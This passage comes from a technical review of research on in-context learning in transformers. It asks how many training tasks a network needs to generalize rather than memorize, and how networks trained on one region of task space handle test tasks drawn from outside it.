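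Too many tasks could also prevent generalization within the 50,000 training steps. The loss often stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, before it dropped. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. When Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed relabelling for part of every batch, the plateau disappeared and the network still generalized.

### Modular arithmetic

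In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a task is one of 29² = 841 pairs of numbers (a, b), and each example gives x, y and the remainder of ax + by after division by 29. The researchers trained transformers on some of the tasks, with up to 32 examples per prompt, and tested them on the rest. The test tasks come from the same family of 841, so they are unseen in the same sense as those in the regression experiment, although the paper calls them out-of-distribution.

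A six-layer network began to solve unseen tasks when trained on about 256 tasks. As in regression, its accuracy on the training tasks fell as its accuracy on unseen tasks rose. Primes larger than 29 define more possible tasks, and for these primes networks needed more training tasks to generalize.

The examples have no noise, so exact inference only requires eliminating the pairs that don't fit them. A first example with x and y not both zero leaves 29 of the 841 pairs, and a second usually leaves one. A predictor that uses a list of 256 possible tasks has about nine or ten candidates left after the first example, but it usually has no advantage after the second. In regression, noise makes the list useful throughout the prompt. Memorizing the tasks therefore helps less here than in regression, which may be one reason why 256 tasks are enough.

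With very few examples, the networks could answer only queries that were multiples of an earlier input. For example, if the input (1, 2) gave 5, then (3, 6) must give 15. He et al. call this ratio matching. After one example, no predictor could do better on an unknown task, because that example doesn't determine the answer to any other query. With about ten examples, a four-layer network combined several of them and solved nearly all queries, while a two-layer network still relied on ratio matching.

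The four-layer network also tolerated corruption of about 40% of the answers in long prompts. Exact elimination would fail on such prompts, because a prompt with a wrong answer generally fits none of the 841 tasks and so has zero probability under the generalizing predictor's prior.

When the six-layer network was trained on 256 tasks, its accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell as training continued, so He and colleagues had to stop training early to preserve generalization. By Raventós and colleagues' criterion, this network's threshold is above 256 tasks, because further training moved the network away from the general solution.

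The count also depends on favourable training conditions. He and colleagues chose the training pairs in sets of four that share values of a and b, included every task equally often in each batch, and used the same inputs for all tasks. They could not get the networks to train without the balanced batches and shared inputs. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same arithmetic tasks, the same structured way of choosing pairs, and shared inputs.

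### Linear attention

Two theoretical studies of linear regression replace the transformer with a single layer of linear attention. In the simplified model of Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, the prediction from N examples is

ŷ = x · Γ (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The model's prediction is equivalent to one step of gradient descent from zero, with a learned d × d matrix Γ in place of the step size. Each training task supplies one sequence, so T counts both tasks and sequences. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the excess error over the best possible Γ falls roughly as d²/T once T is larger than d², apart from logarithmic factors. Far fewer tasks are enough if most of the input variance lies in a few directions. For example, if the variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound on the excess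 error does not depend on d.

However, the best possible Γ can still be much worse than ridge regression. For eight dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the formula that Wu and colleagues derive gives a Γ of 0.63 times the identity matrix and an excess squared error of about 2.9, compared with about 0.26 for ridge regression. Wu and colleagues prove that their model's error is within a constant factor of ridge regression's, but only when test prompts are about as long as the training prompts and the signal is not much stronger than the noise. The second condition does not hold in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues, where the signal variance is 32 times the noise variance.

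In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) count the number of training tasks, k, separately from the number of training sequences, n. They find that when the dimension d is large, the error depends on k/d and n/d². The number of sequences has to grow with d² because the layer has about d² weights to fit. The number of tasks only has to grow with d, because estimating the covariance of a d-dimensional Gaussian takes on the order of d vectors.

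Their measure of generalization is the error on unseen tasks minus the error on training tasks. It is zero for ridge regression, which treats both alike. For the linear attention layer, in the limit of long prompts and many training sequences, the difference is proportional to 1 − k/d when k is smaller than d, and zero when k is larger. This makes sense because fewer than d task vectors leave some directions with no training tasks. With prompts of limited length, the change is less abrupt, and for large k the difference falls in proportion to d/k. dMMSE would need a list of training tasks exponentially long in d to do comparably well on unseen tasks.

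A small difference does not necessarily mean the predictions are good, since a network that ignored the examples would do about equally badly on both kinds of task. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, though simulations of the layer agree with the resulting formulas. Lu and colleagues found a similar transition in small softmax transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, where the difference approached zero at slightly fewer than d tasks.

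### Why the counts differ

All five studies find that networks trained on too few tasks do worse on unseen tasks, but they disagree widely about how many tasks are enough:

| Study | Setting | Tasks needed | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression in 8 dimensions | 2¹⁴–2¹⁵ (base), 2¹¹–2¹² (small) | More data moves the network towards ridge regression |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Transformed images | At least 2¹³ | Accuracy on unseen tasks rises with examples |
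| He and colleagues | Arithmetic modulo 29 | About 2⁸ | High accuracy on unseen tasks, with early stopping |
| Lu and colleagues | Regression, linear attention | About d | Similar error on training and unseen tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | Regression, linear attention | Order of d² | Error close to that of the best Γ |

The studies disagree partly because they use different criteria. Raventós and colleagues would have reported a threshold of a little over 2⁶ tasks if they had only asked when the transformer starts to beat dMMSE on unseen tasks. The two linear-attention results are compatible, because a study that gives each task only one sequence needs d² tasks to get d² sequences. When the number of tasks and the number of sequences are set separately, about d tasks are enough, given enough sequences.

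In eight dimensions, these theories would put the threshold at 8 tasks or some multiple of 64, but the base transformer needed more than 16,000. A major reason for this gap is that a linear attention layer cannot implement dMMSE. Γ has only 64 entries, and the layer cannot compute the exponential weights that single out one vector from a long list. It can favour the training tasks only by favouring some directions over others, and this advantage shrinks once the training tasks cover every direction. A multilayer transformer can come close to dMMSE, so its threshold also depends on how well memorizing competes with the general solution during training.

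This does not explain why the softmax transformers of Lu and colleagues generalized with fewer than d tasks, but their size and training data might. In 20 dimensions, they were trained on 4,000 sequences, or about 200 per task when there were 20 tasks. The base network of Raventós and colleagues was trained on two million sequences per task when it memorized 64 tasks. The networks of Lu and colleagues were also much smaller, with two layers and an internal width of d + 1. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a smaller network and, below the threshold, less data per task both favoured ridge regression over dMMSE. No experiment has varied these factors across the two set-ups to test whether they explain the difference.

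Increasing model size can help or hinder generalization to unseen tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found that only sufficiently large networks generalized, and He and colleagues needed at least two layers, presumably because smaller networks can't carry out the general procedure. Beyond that point, extra capacity can make memorizing easier. Extra capacity raised the threshold of the small regression transformer, and in modular arithmetic with 256 training tasks, the six-layer network lost its ability to solve unseen tasks while a four-layer network kept much of it.

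## Studies of training dynamics and circuits

Raventós and colleagues trained regression networks on about 2¹⁵ tasks, and the networks stayed close to ridge regression even though dMMSE would have given them a lower training loss. The six-layer arithmetic network of He and colleagues reached a general solution and later lost it. The training loss alone can't explain either result, because it determines which predictor is best on the training tasks but not which one gradient descent reaches first, how long it stays there, or whether the network can store those tasks.

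### Earlier explanations

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that learned to classify an item by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt, but lost this in-context learning ability after long training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call this pattern transient generalization, in which a network first behaves like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one.

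In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization During In-Context Learning*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) simplified the classification task and analysed its training mathematically. They identified two parts of the network that compete during training, a memorizing subcircuit and a generalizing one, and explained the outcome by how fast each learns.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on finite lists of Markov chains and found four competing algorithms. They described each network as a weighted average of the four. Because they fitted these weights separately for every list length and amount of training, the weights show which algorithms dominate in each setting but don't explain why.

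In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll and colleagues studied the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. With an intermediate number of training tasks, their networks first approximated ridge regression and later dMMSE. They attributed the change to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Their measure of complexity depends on the architecture, and they couldn't compute it for the two predictors, so their account remained qualitative.

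### Four predictors for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used the setting of Park and colleagues to study how a network carries out each algorithm and why it switches from one to another. They drew a fixed list of K chains, each with ten states and uniformly random transition probabilities. Each training sequence came from one chain on the list and had up to 256 states. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention block followed by a small feedforward network.

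They compared the trained network with four predictors. In the table, n is the length of the sequence so far, nᵢ is the number of visits to state i, and mᵢⱼ is the number of times state j followed state i.

| Predictor | Evidence from the sequence | Probability that j follows the current state i |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Visits to each state | (nⱼ + 1)/(n + 10) |
| 2-Gen | Transitions between states | (mᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + 10) |
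| 1-Mem | Visits to each state | Average over listed chains, weighted by how well their long-run state frequencies fit |
| 2-Mem | Transitions between states | Average over listed chains, weighted by how well their transition probabilities fit |

2-Mem is the memorizing predictor for this list, and 2-Gen is the generalizing one. 1-Mem and 1-Gen have the same kinds of prior but ignore the order of the states when they infer from the sequence. Suppose state B followed the current state three times out of five and accounts for 12 of the first 100 states. 2-Gen then gives B a probability of 4/15, or 0.27, while 1-Gen gives it 13/110, or 0.12.

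Memorizing has an advantage at these sequence lengths because identifying one of 128 known chains takes much less evidence than estimating 90 free transition probabilities. 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, whereas 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to match it.

Early in training, the network's predictions were closest to 1-Gen for every list length. With short lists, the network moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With longer lists, it switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then predicted new chains about as well as possible. At intermediate lengths, it later drifted from 2-Gen to 2-Mem and lost this ability. The new chains were unseen tasks generated by the same random process as the list, though Gibson and colleagues call them out-of-distribution.

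### The circuit behind each predictor

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on each connection between two parts of the network with that signal's average over a batch of sequences. They counted a connection as part of the circuit if replacing its signal changed the predictions a lot.

In the 1-Gen circuit, the first attention layer averages all positions about equally to get the state frequencies, and a feedforward network turns these into a prediction. The 1-Mem circuit computes the same average, but its feedforward networks combine it with the current state to retrieve transition probabilities stored in the weights.

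The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which uses both attention layers. The first layer copies the previous state into each position. The second attends to positions whose previous state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. After the sequence A B C A C B A, B and C have each followed A once, so the circuit gives them equal probability. This works for any chain because the circuit does not retrieve anything from the training list.

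2-Mem also begins by copying the previous state into each position, but a feedforward network then gives every pair of neighbouring states its own code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce what Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The last feedforward network combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the appropriate transition probabilities.

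The pair code has to be nonlinear. If it were the sum of a code for the previous state and a code for the current state, the average would show only how often each state occurred. It could not distinguish long sequences of the form ABABAB from ones of the form AABBAABB, even though their transitions differ.

In a network trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vectors of one sequence with those of a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the other chain while still using the current state of the original sequence. In further tests, a linear decoder recovered the chain's identity from the task vectors more easily than it recovered the transition counts, as long as the list of chains was short enough for the network's width. These networks therefore resemble the memorizing predictor internally as well as in their outputs, since they keep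 evidence about which chain is active separate from the stored chains.

However, a network that uses a task vector is not necessarily memorizing. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network with only this circuit and no induction head. Its loss on long lists approached that of 2-Gen when the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold the whole table of transition probabilities.

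### The lower threshold: which circuit forms first

Gibson and colleagues estimate that about 94 chains separate the lists that lead straight to memorization from those that lead to 2-Gen. They explain this threshold, K₁, by a race between the 1-Mem and 2-Gen circuits. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted average

ϑ × a + (1 − ϑ) × b

where a and b are the probabilities that the two circuits give to the state that actually comes next. Gradient descent increases ϑ when a is larger than b. The gradient that trains the first circuit also contains the factor ϑ, and the gradient that trains the second contains 1 − ϑ. At ϑ = 0.9, the second circuit receives only a tenth of the training signal it would receive alone. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

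The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on K, while the time needed to memorize the list increases with K. Near the threshold, which happens first depends on the network's initial weights. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

In the strongest test of this explanation, Gibson and colleagues cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size. This slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and K₁ roughly doubled. They also gave the network the true chain's identity, which sped up memorization and raised K₁ about tenfold. The second result is weaker evidence for a race because the extra input also removes the need to infer the chain from the sequence.

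The switch to 2-Gen is abrupt for a separate reason. In a simplified transformer with eight parameters besides its position weights, an induction head depends mainly on two parameters, which set how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second attends to matching states. While both are near zero, increasing either one barely improves the predictions, but the small gradients are positive on average. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little. Both parameters grow slowly until the matching becomes effective, and the loss then drops suddenly.

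For sequences of fixed length T, the theory predicts a waiting time proportional to T/log T, so lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait before the drop about 3.2 times as long. Simulations with ordinary gradient descent matched this prediction. The relation did not hold with rotary position encodings, which mark positions by rotating the network's internal vectors. The main experiments used these encodings, so the theory explains why the switch is abrupt but not when it happened in those experiments.

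### The upper threshold: what the network can store

Because 2-Mem has a lower expected training loss than 2-Gen, a network that has formed an induction head can keep reducing its loss by memorizing. Gibson and colleagues measured the interval between the appearance of 2-Gen and the point at which the training loss fell below 2-Gen's, which is impossible without some memorization. The interval grew roughly as

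(K₂ − K)^(−2)

with K₂ at about 7,000. By this formula, generalization lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. Above K₂, the network should never reach the memorizing phase.

This threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite training run can show that a network will generalize forever. A second estimate used the share of chains on which the network did better than 2-Gen. With more than about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them, and a straight line through the declining shares reached zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on the trends continuing beyond the data.

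The researchers attribute K₂ to limited storage. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 free transition probabilities, while a network with the dimensions they describe has only about 90,000 weights. In the reduced network, removing a hidden layer from the part that retrieves the transition probabilities lowered the corresponding threshold about tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made little difference. Larger task vectors raised the threshold. The main bottleneck in the reduced network is therefore converting a task vector into the right probabilities. The evidence that the full transformer has the same bottleneck is only indirect.

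The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues doesn't correspond neatly to K₂. At 2¹⁵ tasks, their list had about 262,000 coefficients, while a standard GPT-2 layout with their base network's dimensions has about 1.6 million weights. Storage could still be a problem if retrieving the coefficients requires many more weights than there are coefficients, but widening the network didn't move the threshold.

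### Too little data to learn the list

Memorization can also come late because there is not yet enough training data to determine the tasks precisely. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive how much data this takes in a simple model of documents. There are K topics, each a random probability distribution over V words. A document has L words drawn independently from one topic, and the training corpus has n documents.

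The generalizing predictor is Laplace's rule extended to V words. It adds one to each word's count and divides by the new total. After t words, when t is much larger than V, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the topic by about (V − 1)/(2t).

The same expression gives the cost of learning the list. A corpus contains about nL/K words from each topic. An ideal learner that can tell which documents share a topic has to estimate V − 1 free probabilities from these words. Replacing t with nL/K gives an excess loss of about

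K(V − 1)/(2nL)

over a predictor that already knows the list. Cagnetta and Christensen also derive this result from the amount of information that each additional document provides about the topics. Take 512 topics, 32 words and documents of length 128. With ten training documents per topic, the ideal learner's excess loss is 0.012 nats per word, while the generalizing predictor still has an excess of about 0.12 at the end of a document.

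The general rule takes less data to learn than the memorizing predictor. It is linear in the word counts before normalization, so a learner has only about V² parameters to estimate, regardless of the number of topics. The memorizing predictor depends exponentially on the counts and contains a separate set of probabilities for every topic. With enough topics, a learner has enough data for the general rule before it has enough for the memorizing predictor, and adding topics lengthens the period between the two.

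Cagnetta and Christensen report that one-layer transformers followed these predictions without fitted parameters. With 512 topics, the loss on new topics fell towards that of the generalizing predictor and later rose as the network specialized. The losses on fresh documents from the training topics lay on a single curve for different numbers of topics, words and documents when plotted against nL/(KV), the number of training words per free probability.

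However, a shortage of data cannot be the main reason for the other results. Raventós and colleagues trained their base network on about two billion targets, or 7,800 for each coefficient on a list of 2¹⁵ tasks. At their lower threshold, Gibson and colleagues trained on about 39,000 states per free transition probability within 10,000 steps. An ideal learner would have learned both lists very accurately from this much data. The topic theory gives a lower limit on the data needed to memorize, and gradient descent can need far more. The theory also has no counterpart to K₂, because in the theory a sufficiently expressive and well-trained network eventually specializes however long the list is.

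### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

Wurgaft and colleagues model the choice between predictors as Bayesian inference carried out during training. They adopt rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under limits on the learner. Their network's prediction is

σ(η) × memorizing prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × generalizing prediction

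where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). At η = 0, the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 2 the memorizing predictor has 88%. After N training steps,

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is than the generalizing predictor's. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The first term is evidence from training and the second is a prior preference for simplicity.

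An ideal Bayesian learner would gather evidence in proportion to the amount of training, N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss falls as a power of N, so its evidence accumulates as N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice as much evidence. They estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its program together with any data it needs. The memorizing program has to include the task list, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, K. The preference for simpler predictors dominates early in training, but the evidence eventually outweighs it.

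They tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on an urn task that is mathematically the same as the topic model. For each configuration, they fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time and tested the formula on the rest. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average. Mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and mean rank correlation was 0.97 on the urn task. Park and colleagues' method, which fits separate weights, would need over 900 numbers for many of the same sets of results.

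Setting η to zero gives the training time at which a network changes from generalizing to memorizing:

N* = [log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If C_M is proportional to K, C_G is negligible and ΔL stays constant, N* grows as K^(β/(1−α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, doubling K makes generalization last about three times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found faster-than-linear growth on the urn task, where they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. At the two longest times, however, networks moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

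The fits show that two predictors and three constants can summarize a lot of training behaviour, but they give less support to the proposed cause. The researchers excluded the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network, and fitted the formula only to predictions on training tasks. Wider networks memorized more, but the formula does not predict this from the width, and the researchers matched it by fitting a smaller β. In the gradient experiment of Gibson and colleagues, slowing one circuit doubled K₁ even though it changed neither predictor's loss or compressed size. The formula could match this if its constants were refitted, but it does not specify how they should change.

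Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, with extra training, networks above the threshold move only towards ridge regression. On the urn task, they found slow movement towards the memorizing predictor even with long lists. This does not settle the question for regression, because their lists had at most 4,096 tasks, fewer than the 16,000 or more at which the base regression network changed direction, and the threshold varies between settings.

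### Bayesian under which prior

Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal under the Gaussian prior but not under the list of training tasks, so Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. In their account, even choosing the generalizing predictor can be optimal for a learner that is biased toward simple solutions and uses its training data inefficiently.

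The weight σ(η) in their formula stays the same throughout a prompt, so the formula is not equivalent to one Bayesian predictor with a broader prior. Suppose a Bayesian coin predictor gives half its prior to the list of 0.2 and 0.8 coins and half to uniformly random biases. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours the uniform half by about 8,500 to one, so the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.60. Averaging the predictions from the two halves with fixed equal weights gives 0.70, because the fixed average does not use the tosses to judge whether the coin is on the list.

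The same reasoning limits which prior could describe the regression networks. At 2¹⁵ tasks, 15 examples from a training task favour the list of training tasks over the Gaussian prior by at least 4.6 nats on average, or about 100 to one. A Bayesian predictor that gave the two equal prior weight would answer almost exactly like dMMSE. To stay close to ridge regression, it would have to give the list far less than 1% of its prior weight, even though every training sequence came from the list. Such a network can therefore fairly be called Bayesian in how it uses a prompt, and non-Bayesian in that its apparent prior differs from the distribution it trained on.

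Almost any predictor can be called Bayesian if one chooses its prior afterwards. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences is equivalent to drawing a task from some prior and then drawing independent examples from that task. The claim that a network is Bayesian becomes testable if one can recover the prior from the network and check how it is updated.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimate a network's implied prior and posterior with predictive Monte Carlo. They sample many long continuations from the network, feeding each generated symbol back as input, and estimate a task from each completed sequence. The estimates from an empty prompt give the implied prior, and those from a real prompt give the implied posterior. Before any tosses, the two-coin predictor and the uniform-prior predictor both give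 heads a probability of 0.5, but their continuations differ. The first predictor's sequences end up with about 20% or 80% heads, while the second's are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

Comparing average predictions can miss such differences. Aswadi and colleagues give the example x = (1, 1), y = 1 in two-dimensional regression. A Gaussian prior and a prior under which many coefficients are likely to be near zero both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5). At the new input (1, −1), both give a mean prediction of zero, but the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other. The mean squared distances that Raventós and colleagues used cannot distinguish these cases.

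For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly random biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior was close to the exact one, whose mean is 0.18. Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. The change from memorizing to generalizing with longer lists, and the later return to memorizing, appeared in both the implied beliefs and the predictions. This is more direct evidence for the broader-prior description than a match between average predictions.

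The method relies on the generated sequences being exchangeable or, for Markov chains, having probabilities that depend only on the starting state and the transition counts. A trained network satisfies these conditions only approximately, and small errors can accumulate as it conditions on its own output. For regression, the researchers also divided the targets into discrete values, so their networks were not exact copies of the earlier ones. Recovering a prior also does not explain why training produced it.

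### Separating the explanations

The proposed causes can operate together, but they predict different responses to changes in training:

| Cause of delayed memorization | Work | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The generalizing circuit forms first | Nguyen and Reddy; Gibson and colleagues on K₁ | Start training from a network that has already memorized the list |
| The network cannot store the list | Gibson and colleagues on K₂ | Enlarge only the part that retrieves stored tasks |
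| The data do not determine the list well enough | Cagnetta and Christensen | Vary the amount of data per task parameter |
| The list is too complex | Carroll and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues | Compare equally long lists that compress to different sizes |

If a network fails to memorize only because of a race between circuits, a network that starts with a memorizing circuit should keep it. If it fails because it cannot store the list of tasks, there should be no complete memorizing solution to start from, and more capacity should help it memorize. Researchers could test the complexity account with lists that follow a simple pattern, as long as they keep the tasks equally easy to tell apart.

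Longer training near K₂ would distinguish the storage account from the trade-off formula. Generalization should last nine times as long with 6,000 chains as with 4,000 under Gibson and colleagues' power law, but only about twice as long if the time grows as K^1.6, as in the earlier example. Wurgaft and colleagues also expect generalization to last indefinitely if the two predictors become nearly identical, but that cannot explain K₂, because at 7,000 chains an exact memorizing predictor would still have a lower training loss than the generalizing one.

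An experimenter could test whether the weight on each predictor changes within a prompt by giving a long prompt from an unseen task to a network halfway between memorizing and generalizing. If the fixed-weight formula is right, the network's predictions should stay about halfway between the two predictors throughout the prompt. If the network instead uses a prior that includes both the list and the wider distribution, its predictions should move towards the generalizing predictor as examples accumulate.

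## Experiments with test tasks outside the region covered in training

Raventós and colleagues drew their unseen regression vectors from the same Gaussian as the training vectors. A harder test is to draw the training tasks from one region and the test tasks from outside it. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only that region can't learn such a test task, and with many noisy examples it converges to the closest task in the region. Trained transformers sometimes do much better than this predictor and sometimes much worse.

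### Regression vectors from a spherical cap

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on regression vectors from one part of the unit sphere in ten dimensions and tested them on the rest. The training region was a cap containing every unit vector within an angle φ of a fixed vector v. At φ = 90° the cap is half the sphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. Each training sequence had a new vector from the cap and 50 examples with standard Gaussian inputs. The researchers trained twelve ten-layer networks, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on 5°-wide bands of the sphere, measured by angle from v. The last band, from 175° to 180°, is opposite the centre of the cap.

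Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors from the cap and worse on vectors outside it. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly the same at every test angle, including angles outside the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°. A second run with new initial weights gave the same pattern, and the change occurred at about 120° in networks with two, three and ten layers.

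Goddard and colleagues locate the transition by dividing the standard deviation of the error across test angles by the mean error and looking for a sharp drop in this ratio. A network that was equally bad at every angle would also have a small ratio, so a small ratio indicates a general solution only if the error is also low.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap leaves out less of the sphere than its angle suggests:

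| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere, 3 dimensions | Share of the sphere, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% |

The region missing from training is therefore small, although its farthest point is still 60° from the nearest training vector. But the share of the sphere covered in training doesn't determine the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues also found the transition near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only three quarters of the sphere.

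Lower training loss doesn't explain the failures outside wide caps either. Consider a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over the whole sphere. On tasks from a cap that covers a share s of the sphere, its total log loss exceeds that of a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over the cap by at most log(1/s). In ten dimensions, this bound is 4.9 nats for a 45° cap but only 0.06 nats for a 120° cap, summed over all the targets in a sequence. In the noisy experiment, the network trained on the 120° cap still did worse outside it, although a solution for the whole sphere would have added almost nothing to its training loss. A more likely reason is that training never penalized errors outside the cap. Why the change comes near 120° remains unexplained, and Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of it to future work.

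Inside their caps, the specialized networks had lower errors than ordinary least squares on short prompts, because training had given them information about the region and least squares uses no prior information. On long prompts, however, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error didn't fall exactly to zero after ten noiseless examples.

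Networks trained on narrow caps also specialized in two stages. Early in training, a network trained on a 45° cap had about the same loss as one that received only the component of each input along v. It later learned to use the other directions as well.

### Number of tasks, vector length and nonlinear tasks

These networks saw a new task in every sequence. To test how cap width interacts with the number of training tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, with four networks for each combination of twelve cap widths and ten list lengths. They divided each loss by the largest possible loss in the region being tested and counted a result below 0.01 as good generalization. The largest possible loss on the whole sphere is 4, so the cutoff for tasks opposite the cap is a loss of 0.04.

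Networks trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on other vectors, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalized within the cap but not beyond it. When the many tasks came from a wide cap, the networks also solved tasks on the opposite side. With fewer training tasks, a network needed a wider cap to do this. But when tasks were few, a wide cap also made it harder to generalize inside the cap, perhaps because the tasks lay further apart. The number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues' networks needed roughly doubled when the dimension doubled, while the threshold angle stayed at about 120°.

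In another test, networks trained on unit task vectors received task vectors from the same cap on a sphere of radius R. With φ of about 45° or more, they generalized to vectors shorter than 1. For very short vectors, part of this success is automatic, because predicting zero gives an error of only R². But averaging over training tasks can't explain all of it. Every average of vectors from a 45° cap has a component of at least 0.71 along v, so no such average equals 0.5v. The networks also generalized to shorter vectors at values of φ far below the 120° needed to generalize to the opposite side of the sphere.

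The same kind of transition appeared at about 135° in a classification task, in which the label depends only on whether w·x is positive. For nonlinear regression, the researchers used small neural networks with three inputs, three hidden units and twelve weights. The transition was again near 135° when they drew the two layers' weights from caps on separate spheres, but it was near 60° when they drew all twelve weights from a cap on one sphere.

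The 60° result is hard to compare with the others because the angle between two weight vectors is a poor measure of how much their functions differ. Near the centre of this cap, a single first-layer weight accounts for almost all of the weight vector's length, so the output weights and the function itself are close to zero. The same is true at the opposite pole, so tasks about 180° apart can be nearly identical. Goddard and colleagues did find that test error rose and then fell with angle in this version.

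### Whether the networks beat the Bayes-optimal predictor

Goddard and colleagues claim that their networks outperform the Bayes-optimal predictor on tasks outside the cap. This would not contradict the theory, because the predictor is optimal only on average over its prior, which here is limited to the cap. However, their calculation of the predictor's error has two faults.

The posterior mean generally lies outside the cap, although they argue that it must lie in the cap because the prior gives no probability to anything outside it. If they were right, the best possible Bayesian estimate would be the cap vector closest to the true one. But the posterior mean is an average of unit vectors, so its length is generally less than 1. It lies in the cap's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of cap vectors, which extends into the interior of the sphere.

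The distinction matters a lot for the size of the error. With standard Gaussian inputs, an estimate ŵ has an excess squared error of ‖ŵ − w‖². For a task exactly opposite the centre of the cap, the closest cap vector gives an error of 2 + 2cos φ, while the closest point in the convex hull gives (1 + cos φ)²:

| Half-angle of the cap | Closest vector in the cap | Closest point in the convex hull | Always predicting zero |
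|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3.41 | 2.91 | 1 |
| 90° | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 135° | 0.59 | 0.09 | 1 |

A network that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would therefore beat the closest cap vector whenever the cap was narrower than 120°. Goddard and colleagues describe networks trained on caps of 45° or more as showing nontrivial generalization because they beat the closest cap vector. For the narrower of these caps, beating it is weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful about the opposite task.

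The second fault concerns prompts without noise. Ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions fit only the true vector, so if that vector lies outside the cap, the posterior and the Bayes-optimal error are undefined. If we instead assume a little noise and let its variance shrink towards zero, the posterior concentrates on the cap vector with the smallest squared error on the examples. That vector is near the cap vector closest to the true one only when the prompt is long, so the "closest task" baseline is a limiting case rather than a bound that holds for every prompt.

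The claim holds up much better for wide caps. No average of vectors from a 120° cap can bring the error on the opposite task below 0.25, while the cutoff for good generalization in the 480-network experiment was 0.04. A network that meets this cutoff does something no Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior could do. Its predictions may still be close to Bayesian under another prior, such as a uniform distribution over the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their results.

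### Tasks in the span of the training tasks

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation for success on apparently new tasks, which is that the test vectors lie in the span of the training vectors. The span is the set of all weighted sums of the training vectors. The weights can be negative or large, so the span is much bigger than the convex hull.

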